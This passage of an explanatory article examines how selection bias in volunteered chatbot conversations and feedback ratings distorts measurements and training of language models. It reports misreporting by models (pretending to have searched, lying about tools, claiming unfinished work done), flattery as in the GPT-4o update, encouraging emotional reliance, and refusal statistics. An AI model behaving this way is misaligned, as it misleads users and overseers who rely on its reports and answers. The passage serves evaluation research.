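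That agreement may be partly luck, because Hicke and Tomlinson's figure of 21.6% for creative writing also gives each user equal weight. Their category is somewhat wider, and they included other languages. A template requesting prompts for the image generator Midjourney may also have inflated the figure. It appears 145,547 times in WildChat-4.8M and, unlike the other most common templates, was not confined to the surges after September 2024. If the classifier counted those requests as creative writing, many of the users counted as writing stories wanted images.

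Volunteered conversations show that people use chatbots to generate stories, and that some come back to the same story for months. Gupta and colleagues found that among users with at least two fiction conversations, 42% of the average person's opening prompts were repeats or near-repeats of earlier ones. For the most active 2% the figure was 69%, and for the ten most active it was 85%. A company designing a tool for fiction could learn from this that some users want many versions of one scene, but not how many such users there are.

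Volunteered conversations are stronger evidence that people use chatbots for something than of how they do it. WildChat was free, needed no account and lacked ChatGPT's usual limits on use, which made it easy to request a scene a thousand times. Gupta and colleagues think similar users probably exist on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but those users may behave differently there. Conversation lengths do differ. *Bowling with ChatGPT* examined histories that people had obtained from OpenAI under European data protection law, and found an average of about six turns per conversation, nearly twice as many as among WildChat's frequent users.

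The Australian study is also better evidence of what people ask about than of how often they ask it. Ma and colleagues found people asking about Australian laws, regulators, schools, housing, immigration and public services. A developer can use those conversations to test whether a model knows the rules for renting a flat in Melbourne, regardless of what share of Australians ask about it. The finding that most of the conversations were work-related is much weaker evidence of how Australians use chatbots. In OpenAI's global data, only 27% of messages in June 2025 concerned work, and an Australian company that ran its own software through WildChat could have added thousands of work requests by itself.

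It is riskier to infer from volunteered conversations that a need is rare. Hardly anyone used WildChat to find a website, and few asked it about travel, home repairs or problems with a phone. Copilot's users asked about all of these regularly, so a developer who relied on WildChat to decide what to improve would probably neglect them.

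## Measuring a model's behavior and values on volunteered conversations

As Anthropic's sycophancy figures showed, how often a chatbot fails overall, for example by flattering a user or inventing a fact, depends partly on the mix of topics in the data. The exact relationship is:

overall rate = sum over all kinds of (share of conversations × failure rate within that kind)

Relationship conversations made up 12% of the guidance conversations and had a sycophancy rate of 25%. They therefore contributed 3 percentage points to Anthropic's overall rate of 9%, or a third of the sycophancy.

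Volunteering can distort both factors. It changes the shares if people hold back some kinds of conversation. It also changes the failure rates if the conversations they do share are unusual for their kind.

Wrong shares alone can reverse a comparison between two models. In the earlier example, 5% of all conversations were emotional, but only 2.56% of the volunteered ones were. Suppose a company tests two models on them:

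| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in emotional conversations | 10% | 2% |
| Fails in other conversations | 1% | 1.3% |
| **Overall, all conversations** | **1.45%** | **1.34%** |
| **Overall, volunteered conversations** | **1.23%** | **1.32%** |

Model A's true failure rate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45%, so B is the better model. A looks better on the volunteered conversations, even though the failure rates measured for each kind of conversation are exactly right. This happens whenever emotional conversations make up less than 3.6% of the sample. A company that relied on the overall rate from the volunteered conversations would release A, which fails five times as often as B with people in distress.

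This reversal is possible only because each model fails less often in one of the two kinds of conversation. If B failed less often in both, it would have the lower overall rate whatever the mix of conversations. The company could avoid the mistake by comparing the models on each kind separately. Its 97,500 volunteered conversations include 2,500 emotional ones, in which A would fail about 250 times and B about 50.

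In practice, the shares can be much further off than in this example. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports that only 92 of 10,000 English requests from WildChat, or 0.9%, asked for advice. Anthropic's figure for personal guidance was about 6%. The definitions differ, and the WildChat figure uses only the first message of each conversation. If a model were sycophantic in 9% of advice conversations and never in any others, its overall rate would be 0.08% using the WildChat share and 0.54% using Anthropic's.

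### Which values a model expresses

A chatbot's values are harder to define than its failures, but the same arithmetic applies to both. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) defined a value as any normative consideration that seemed to influence Claude's reply, such as honesty or efficiency. The study started with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from Claude's Free and Pro plans in one week of February 2025. A small Claude model rated how much subjective judgment each conversation required on a four-level scale, and the researchers kept those in the top two levels. This filter would drop a question about the capital of France but keep one about whether to change careers. It left 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the sample.

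A larger Claude model then listed the values in Claude's replies, in one to four words each. It included values that Claude only implied, for instance by redirecting a request. Because nobody at Anthropic read these conversations, Huang and colleagues illustrated the labels with conversations from WildChat. In one, a user wanted proof that currency trading is forbidden in Islam, and ChatGPT described both sides of the question and suggested asking a scholar. The labels were "epistemic humility", "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise". In another, a user wanted shorter product titles for a shop selling artificial food, and the labels were "helpfulness", "efficiency", "clarity" and "practical competence".

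The method found 3,307 different values in Claude's replies. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of the subjective conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Many others depended heavily on the task. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately often in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

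To find these links, Huang and colleagues compared the number of conversations that combined a given task and value with the number they would expect if the two were unrelated. They expressed the difference in standard errors and treated anything above 4.33 as significant. For historical accuracy and controversial events, it was 24.55. (Such scores grow with the size of the sample, so they show that a link exists more than how strong it is.)

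A list of a model's most common values therefore depends on who is sampled. Claude's top five values in creative writing included "emotional authenticity" (third) but not thoroughness, while its top five in software work included thoroughness (second) but not emotional authenticity. Volunteers who mostly want stories, as many of WildChat's did, would make the same model look more emotional and less thorough. A different list would not by itself show that the model's character had changed.

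Huang and colleagues' comparison of different Claude models shows how confusing this can get. Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users' values, often by refusing a request, in 9.5% of its subjective conversations. In the main sample, which was mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure was 3.0%. But in the two kinds of task that the researchers matched between models, Opus resisted less:

| Strong resistance | Main sample | Claude 3 Opus |
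|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 9.4% | 7.9% |
| Software development | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| **All subjective conversations** | **3.0%** | **9.5%** |

People used Opus for different tasks. The largest category was writing complete academic papers, at 17.2%. Creative writing made up 15.3% and contributed only about 1.2 of the 9.5 percentage points of resistance, so most of the resistance came from tasks outside this comparison. Opus may have been stricter in those tasks, or its users may have made more objectionable requests. Either way, "Opus resists three times as often" would be a misleading summary.

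Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, dealt with this problem more carefully. It used 309,815 subjective conversations, which The Decoder dates to two weeks in May 2026, drawn equally from three models and 20 languages (about 5,000 per combination). Claude marked which of 339 broader values were present in each reply, and the researchers combined values that tend to occur together into four scales, such as warmth versus rigor. They then adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed.

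After these adjustments, the models still differed modestly. On the scale from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations toward caution and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 toward deference. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time.

Equal sampling works for comparing models but not for describing typical use, because each language makes up 5% of the sample regardless of how many people use it with Claude. The adjustments account only for what Anthropic recorded. If people choose Opus 4.7 for their most serious health questions and Sonnet 4.6 for minor ones, some of Opus 4.7's extra caution may come from the questions.

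Neither study relied on volunteered conversations for its main results, but Huang and colleagues used some to check their labels for Claude's values. Human reviewers examined 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback and found the labels reasonable in 98.8% of them. This is reassuring about the kinds of conversation that people submit, but if hardly anyone submits conversations about, say, sexual abuse, the labels' accuracy in those conversations is unknown.

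### Unusual cases within a topic

People may also decide whether to share a conversation because of how the chatbot behaved in it. Model A fails in 10% of emotional conversations. If users were twice as willing to share the failures as the successes, the measured rate would be 18%, and if they were half as willing, it would be 5%. Looking at each topic separately doesn't fix this, because the measured rate is wrong even within a single topic.

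Feedback buttons are especially likely to cause this problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't their own, or acting against their own values. Among 1.5 million Claude conversations, fewer than one in a thousand posed a severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common of the severe risks. To track changes over time, they used conversations that users had submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. In these conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common, particularly after May 2025.

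Sharma and colleagues warn that a change in who gives feedback could explain the trend. Suppose conversations with these risks always make up 1% of all conversations. If users were at first twice as likely to submit them as other conversations, they would make up 2.0% of the feedback. If users became three times as likely to submit them, the share would rise to 2.9% with no change in Claude. This is plausible because conversations with these risks received a thumbs-up more often than average. New users who tend to give a thumbs-up when Claude agrees with them could produce a similar rise.

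Researchers can remove part of this problem by cutting off a volunteered conversation after one of the user's messages and having the model they want to test write the next reply. The user decided to share the conversation before that reply existed, so its quality can't have influenced the decision.

The users' messages may still be unusual. In Anthropic's guidance study, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations in which people pushed back and in 9% of the others. If 15% of conversations included pushback and people were twice as likely to share those, the measured rate of sycophancy would rise from 10.4% to 11.3%. That error is small, but shared conversations might differ in many other ways.

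New answers also can't show how users would have reacted to them. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) looked for nearly identical requests that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and checked whether the user then wrote again. In WildChat, a refusal by the original GPT-4 made users 17.4 percentage points less likely to write again. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate was that a refusal made them 8.2 points more likely to do so, but it was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Kireyev attributes the estimated increase to persistent users who kept retrying the refused request, and concludes that the effect of refusals on whether users continue has to be measured separately for each product.

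*Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that when users replied to a claim or recommendation they could check, they questioned or disputed it 30.3% of the time in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat, another volunteered collection. ShareChat's users may be more skeptical, or people may like to post conversations in which they caught the chatbot making a mistake.

### OpenAI's test of WildChat

OpenAI can compare volunteered data with a better source, the conversations from its own product. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, June 2026) reports such a comparison. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models (o3 and four versions of GPT-5) each write a new final reply. The original GPT-5, one of the five, also graded all the replies in 19 categories, including harassment, fabricated facts and encouraging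 emotional reliance. They then compared the results with estimated rates in production data, based on roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

The WildChat conversations predicted production rates better than one might expect, given that they were two to three years old. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the production rate. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models within each category by WildChat rate and by production rate. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57 across 18 categories.

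An error of 1.04 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 11. If the rate predicted from WildChat is 10 replies encouraging emotional reliance per 100,000, the production rate could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 110 per 100,000, and one prediction in twenty would be even further off. For a chatbot that sends 100 million replies a day, that range is about 900 to 110,000 harmful replies a day.

But the rates in the test covered four orders of magnitude. Someone who always guessed the middle of that range could be wrong by a factor of 100, so WildChat provided information about which failures are common and which are rare. Typical errors were also much smaller than the limit of 11. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error of a factor of 2.44 for three of the models. The average error was a factor of 1.75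 with recent ChatGPT conversations as the starting point instead of WildChat.

Some of WildChat's error therefore has causes unrelated to its volunteers, including chance. If a failure occurs in 3 of every 100,000 replies, a random sample of 100,000 could easily contain one case or six.

Predictions can also be wrong because a test differs from the real product. To predict GPT-5.4's behavior, Williams and colleagues had it answer ChatGPT conversations from the time of GPT-5.2. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The production rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to the test setup, and estimated that the change in conversations alone would have caused an error of at most about 2.5.

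WildChat did worst in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic use, meaning longer tasks in which a model works with tools. These categories include lying about tools, claiming to have finished work and promising to continue in the background. WildChat contains little agentic use, and about two-thirds of the conversations in the test had at most two user messages.

Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in the six agentic categories are about 37 times as large as those in the others. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, which include those six. An error factor can't be less than 1, so if both figures were ordinary averages of such factors, the agentic errors could be at most about 4.5 times as large as the others. They describe the 37-fold figure as based on "raw" errors, and a few extreme cases may have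 produced it. The conclusion that WildChat is a poor guide to agentic failures seems more reliable than the 37-fold figure.

The test also can't show how much of the error comes from including only users who agreed to share their conversations. WildChat's conversations are older than today's ChatGPT conversations, come from different users, and involve chatbots with different tools. The effects of these differences may partly cancel each other out.

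### Who was missing from the benchmark

The production data was itself a selected sample, because Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from employees, Enterprise accounts, Codex and the API. Their description covers four of the five models in Sheahan and Carroll's test. The data for the fifth, o3, presumably went through similar filters.

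So the test compared people who had volunteered with people who had not opted out. If someone turned off training before telling ChatGPT about an affair, that conversation is missing from the benchmark, and similar conversations may well be missing from WildChat too. The two sources could then agree even if neither represents ChatGPT's users as a whole.

Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance in 32.1 of every 100,000 replies. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the benchmark left out 20% of ordinary ChatGPT conversations because of opt-outs and temporary chats, and that the rate in those was three times as high. The rate across all conversations would then be about 45 per 100,000, or 1.4 times the benchmark's figure. That would be a serious error in a published rate, but smaller than WildChat's average error. The excluded conversations would have to be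 very numerous or very unusual to change the conclusion that WildChat gives roughly the right magnitude for most chat failures.

If its privacy terms allow it, OpenAI could check this without anyone reading private messages, by running its automatic graders on conversations from users who opted out and publishing only the totals.

### Finding failures, ranking models and estimating rates

Volunteered conversations are most useful for finding failures. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Sheahan and Carroll found it in the model's new answers to WildChat messages at a rate similar to its rate in production. An outside researcher could therefore have used WildChat to discover a problem that didn't exist when users wrote those messages.

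New models also seem to fail in the same ways as old ones. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* sorts failures that users don't visibly react to into eight types, such as confident wrong answers and replies that miss what the user wanted. When current models answered 2,000 of the WildChat prompts, they failed much less often, but the types occurred in similar proportions. A developer could use the types as a checklist, but the 63% of WildChat conversations with some kind of failure doesn't show how often today's chatbots fail.

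Failing to find a behavior in volunteered conversations is weaker evidence than finding it. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 1% chance of appearing in a random sample of 100,000. If it occurs only in conversations that people never share, collecting more volunteered conversations won't reveal it.

The evidence is mixed on whether volunteered conversations rank models correctly. A biased sample can get every rate wrong and still rank the models correctly, because making every model look five times safer doesn't change their order. But if the models are close, a small error can reverse the order. In the example of models A and B, the volunteered rates are within 16% of the true ones, which would count as excellent predictions in OpenAI's test, but they still put the models in the wrong order.

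Williams and colleagues found that, for three versions of GPT-5, WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But many of the differences between models were tiny. For example, the rate of unsafe replies about self-harm was 5.6 per 100,000 in GPT-5, 5.5 in GPT-5.1 and 5.0 in GPT-5.2, and these differences are too small to expect to detect using conversations from 2023.

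Conversations chosen because a model failed in them can be even less reliable for this purpose. OpenAI has a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues used it to predict whether each of nine kinds of harmful content would become more or less common from one model to the next. Predictions from this set were correct in 16 of 27 cases, compared with 20 for predictions from a random sample of ChatGPT conversations. For the 13 larger changes, the set gave 7 correct predictions and the random sample gave 12.

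Anthropic's stress test used conversations submitted through the feedback button in which earlier models had been sycophantic. In the relationship conversations, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. This result calls for caution because, if some of those conversations were included because Opus 4.6 had been sycophantic in them, the comparison was biased against Opus 4.6.

WildChat prompts seem to rank models much better when the models differ more. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. They compared the results with scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. For the 11 models with both scores, the two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. GPT-5.4 might favor OpenAI's models, but replacing it with o3, another OpenAI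 model, hardly changed the order.

This agreement suggests that the choice of conversations matters little for a broad ranking of very different models. It doesn't show that the ranking matches how the models behave with their real users, because Petri doesn't test them with real users either. If newer models do better on both tests, that alone would produce much of the agreement. Other companies would need to repeat OpenAI's comparison with their own production data, particularly since WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models.

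Volunteered conversations can give rough rates for ordinary chat. With an estimate that is typically wrong by a factor of two or three, a regulator can tell whether a failure affects one reply in a thousand or one in a million, but not whether a new model halved the problem or one company's chatbot is 20% safer than another's. For example, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the production rate of encouraging emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 replies, a factor of about 2.5. That is a large change for the people affected, but it is only about the size of WildChat's average error.

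## Training on volunteered conversations and feedback

Developers commonly turn a raw language model into a chatbot in three stages, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes. First, the model learns to imitate good answers to a collection of prompts. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Finally, the chatbot writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

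Selection can affect all three stages, because volunteers may supply both the prompts and the ratings. If people never share the conversations in which a chatbot talked them out of seeing a doctor, nobody writes a better answer to those prompts, and no rater gives the bad answer a low rating. Outsiders can rarely tell how much this happens at a particular company. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says that the ratings come from a mix of paid work and consumer use, and that few tools exist for auditing how companies collect them.

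### Selection in the training loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. A developer would like to minimize the average loss over the whole target population, but can only calculate it for the conversations in the data:

training loss = sum of the losses of included conversations ÷ number of included conversations

In terms of each conversation's chance of being included, this is approximately:

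training loss ≈ sum over all conversations of (chance × loss) ÷ sum of all chances

A conversation's weight in training is therefore its chance of inclusion divided by the average chance. In the earlier example, users shared 5% of their emotional conversations and 10% of the others, for an average of 9.75%. An emotional conversation then gets 0.05 ÷ 0.0975, or about half the weight it should have, and any other conversation gets slightly too much. A conversation that nobody would share has a weight of zero, so the model's answer to it doesn't affect the loss.

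People who share a lot get too much weight if the aim is to serve users equally. The WildChat user who made thousands of requests for nearly the same scene would contribute thousands of terms to the sum unless the developer removed the repeats.

Giving one kind of conversation half its proper weight in training often does little harm. A large model can learn to write gently to a grieving person and briefly to a programmer, so getting better at one needn't make it worse at the other. If people also agree on what a good answer is, as they do about the boiling point of water, and the data include enough examples of each kind of conversation, the same model does best on both the volunteered conversations and all conversations.

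Selection bias becomes a problem when people want different responses to the same prompt. Suppose that 55% of people who ask a chatbot whether to leave their partner would prefer that it ask them questions, and 45% would prefer a verdict. If those who want a verdict are twice as likely to share their ratings, 62% of the shared ratings will favor verdicts.

Many preference datasets assume a Bradley–Terry model, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). In this model, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. With everyone's ratings, the verdict would score 0.20 points below the questions, since ln(0.45 ÷ 0.55) = −0.20. Doubling the odds adds ln 2, or 0.69, which puts the verdict 0.49 points above the questions. The last stage of training then pushes the chatbot to give everybody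 verdicts, although most people preferred the questions. The usual method wouldn't reveal the problem, because it treats disagreement between raters as noise around a single preference.

Selection bias also does harm in the other case, when a kind of conversation hardly appears in the data. If one shared conversation in 100,000 is about being stalked by a relative, a training set of 14,000 has a 13% chance of containing at least one. Without any, the model has to rely on what it learned from other conversations. This may work well, but the developer can't find out by testing the model on more conversations from the same volunteers.

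Suh and Chang found that training can preserve a dataset's peculiarities. They trained models to imitate chatbot users, then had models trained on different datasets pursue the same goals with the same chatbot. A classifier could still identify a model's training dataset much better than chance. When the researchers used these simulated users to test chatbots, the chatbots' scores and the gaps between them also depended on the dataset. Not all of these differences come from who consented to share their conversations.

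### Who presses the feedback buttons

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. These add a second stage of selection, since a rating reaches the training data only if the company is allowed to use the conversation and the user presses a button.

Few people rate a chatbot's responses. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers using a coding assistant at Google. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Software classified about 7% of their messages as negative in tone and 1% as positive, so they showed annoyance far more often than they reported it through ratings.

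Users pressed the buttons even less often on a Chinese chatbot that Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied in *UXBench*. In 40,000 sessions, the researchers counted 65 presses of the dislike button, 199 complaints in words, and 10,337 cases of people repeating a request. All the sessions came from users who had joined an opt-in program, so the people behind the 65 dislikes had volunteered twice, first by joining the program and then by pressing the button.

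Users have little reason to give feedback. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), based on studies at eBay, found that requests for feedback often mentioned no benefit to the user. It also warns that wording such as "provide helpful feedback" can suggest that only some opinions are welcome. The people who do respond may not be typical users. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of recommendation systems, cites earlier findings that explicit feedback overrepresents more expressive people, and that users are more willing to give it about entertainment than about complex tasks. If chatbot users are similar, they will rate jokes more often than tax calculations.

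As with a low consent rate, a low response rate misleads the reward model only if the decision to press depends on the kind of answer. In this made-up example, users are equally happy with frank and flattering answers, but pleased users press thumbs-up three times as often when the answer flatters them:

| | Frank answers | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users pleased | 700 | 700 |
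| Thumbs-up (1% and 3% of pleased users) | 7 | 21 |
| Thumbs-down (2% of displeased users) | 6 | 6 |
| **Positive share of ratings** | **54%** | **78%** |

A reward model trained on these ratings would learn that flattery is better.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and started restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

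In a longer account published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. The update also included changes to the chatbot's memory of past conversations and to the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thinks the ratings probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

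The thumbs data were one suspected cause among several. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account doesn't include results for a version trained without the ratings, the share of users who had pressed the buttons, or how much weight the ratings had received.

OpenAI did not catch the problem before the release. The results of its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that decision wrong.

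The episode could involve two problems: selection, as in the table above, where the ratings overstate how much users like flattery, and the fact that users really do like it. Suppose every user rated every answer, and 800 out of 1,000 users approved of the flattering answers while 700 approved of the frank ones. There would be no selection bias, but training would still reward flattery. A representative panel of raters would solve only the first problem.

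The second problem probably mattered more here, though we can't be sure from OpenAI's account. The company judges such trials by thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. Usage data also covers people who never rate anything, so a positive result there would suggest that approval was widespread, but OpenAI reports only the overall impression.

Other evidence suggests that people sincerely approve of flattery. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that raters tend to endorse answers that match their own beliefs, which would train reward models to favor sycophancy whoever the raters are. Sharma and colleagues, whose study of Claude found that risky conversations attract more thumbs-up than average, also looked at how Claude might distort people's beliefs. The most common way was validating what users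 already thought. Most of these users actively sought the validation and built on it, so their thumbs-up were presumably sincere.

OpenAI's planned remedies mostly address this second problem. The company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before a release, and block a release over concerns about the model's behavior even when users liked the model. It also planned, in some cases, to give early access to users who wanted to give direct feedback. These testers would be another volunteer sample, so although they could well notice flattery that the standard tests miss, their approval would be weak evidence about the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

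### Learning from what users write next

People who ignore the feedback buttons often react in their next message, by thanking the chatbot, correcting it or asking again. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sorted such reactions from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake without correcting it, pointing out a mistake and correcting it, and asking for missing information.

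They labeled 109 conversations by hand, then had the language model GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in many more. Measured against the hand labels for whole conversations, the model found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were correct. A training set of complaints built this way therefore leaves out most complaints and includes many ordinary messages.

Praise was an unreliable sign of a good answer. In both datasets, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Many of the praised answers in LMSYS came from attempts to get around the model's safety rules, in which users encouraged the model to continue with something harmful. In WildChat, by contrast, the requests that led to praise were the best written on average. Training on praise can therefore teach a model different things depending on which volunteers gave it.

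Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in several ways. One method encouraged answers that users had praised and discouraged those they had complained about. In the others, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers for the models to imitate, either to random prompts or to prompts where the original answer had drawn a complaint. For some of the latter, it also saw the complaint. These are the results with WildChat data on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short, human-written questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder questions from real users. Higher scores are better:

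| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as rewards | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers, complaint prompts | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

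Using the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench's short questions but did badly on WildBench's hard ones. Including the tests with LMSYS data, using them beat using random prompts in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench and lost all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. Much of the improvement over the untrained models came from imitating a stronger model.

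Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such tests understate the value of feedback. They gave models 1,000 answers that had drawn real complaints and asked for improved versions. According to an automatic check, a large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when given the complaint and 70% without it, and a small model in 53% and 26%. An AI judge also compared the two versions. But when only the version written with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose that version 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

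The size of the gain is uncertain because the automatic check agreed only weakly with human judgments on real conversations. It agreed well on answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged, and complaints helped there too. This work tested revised answers rather than trained models, so it doesn't show that training on complaints would have worked better than Liu and colleagues found.

The judge's preference isn't always a mistake, either. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model that learned from this to make all pasta vegan would annoy most people. Before their experiment, the researchers used another model to remove such complaints, and it judged only 47.9% of the feedback relevant to everyone asking the same question. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) argues that a follow-up message may justify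 a change only under certain conditions, or no lasting change at all. Selection matters most for these personal preferences. If vegans complain more often than other people, their wishes will be overrepresented, whereas a corrected arithmetic error is useful whoever reported it.

It is also possible to train on follow-up messages without labeling them. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show a model the user's next message and check how that changes the probability of each word in the original answer. (Models actually work with tokens, which can be parts of words.) The training signal for each one is:

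signal = log(probability after seeing the next message ÷ probability before)

Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and objects. The objection lowers the probability of the extra words, and training then makes the model less likely to produce them in future.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmark scores, mostly by small amounts. Its score on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, rose from 49.3 to 51.9. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on the same test but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult math and coding prompts. So even a biased sample can improve a model's general ability to follow instructions. The benchmarks weren't designed to measure how the training affected people whose conversations are missing from the sample.

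The method also adds its own selection step. The researchers started with about 20,000 conversations and had to drop some 6,000 in which the user never wrote again. Some of those users had presumably got what they wanted, while others had given up. Hong and colleagues found that, in a sample of 2,000 complaints, over 83% of conversations ended right after the chatbot responded badly to the complaint. In those conversations, a model trained on follow-ups can learn from the complaint but gets no user feedback on the chatbot's failed response to it.

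### Recruiting the raters

Researchers can instead choose who supplies the ratings. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 English speakers who were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. They recruited 300 people each in the UK and the US to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and set quotas for the rest of the sample so that workers from Europe and North America wouldn't dominate it. The census match was imperfect, and the full sample still leans toward white, Western and educated people.

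Participants filled in a survey about themselves and their values, and 1,396 of them then talked to chatbots. The researchers asked each person for two conversations on any subject, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Each rating comes with a detailed profile of the person who gave it, which most feedback data lacks.

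The models' ranking depended on who rated them. PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, Llama 7B fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of this is chance, since the order of the top models also changed a good deal between random groups of 100 people. But a developer looking for the best model could easily pick a different one depending on which region's ratings they used.

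Kirk and colleagues also simulated the effect of letting some people choose a model for others. They repeatedly drew 100 people from the US sample, found the model each group rated highest, and calculated how well everyone would like it. When only men chose, the whole population was worse off than when a representative group chose. When only white people chose, average satisfaction went up but people who weren't white were worse off, so an average can hide harm to a group the sample leaves out. Even the most popular model was the top choice in only 45% of the conversations it appeared in, usually against three others.

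These results concern choosing between finished models, but later work has used PRISM to train models. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained one copy of a Llama model on ratings from all 1,394 participants with usable data, and another on ratings from 145 participants chosen by lottery to match US adults on seven characteristics, including religion and education. They then used GPT-5.2 to judge which copy's answers better followed 75 principles that a separate, broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on.

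The copy trained on the panel of 145 beat the one trained on everybody 61.8% of the time, despite having a tenth of the data. A copy trained on all the raters, with more weight given to those the lottery was more likely to pick, won only 52.0% of the time. This suggests that who supplies the ratings can matter more than how many there are. But only 56 of the 145 had taken part in the US study, and the rest came mainly from Britain and elsewhere. The researchers also gave every copy the same number of training steps, so the panel's ratings were repeated about 20 times and the full set only twice. The copies ranked in the same order when the researchers shortened the panel's training. However, they drew only one panel, and another might have done better or worse.

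Changing the raters may have quite a narrow effect. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that models trained on women's ratings of toxicity produced less toxic text than models trained on men's. The difference was small (0.035 on the study's scale), and the women's ratings had no significant effect on how emotionally aware the models seemed. A company that missed one group's views on toxicity might therefore get toxicity wrong without damaging the model's other qualities.

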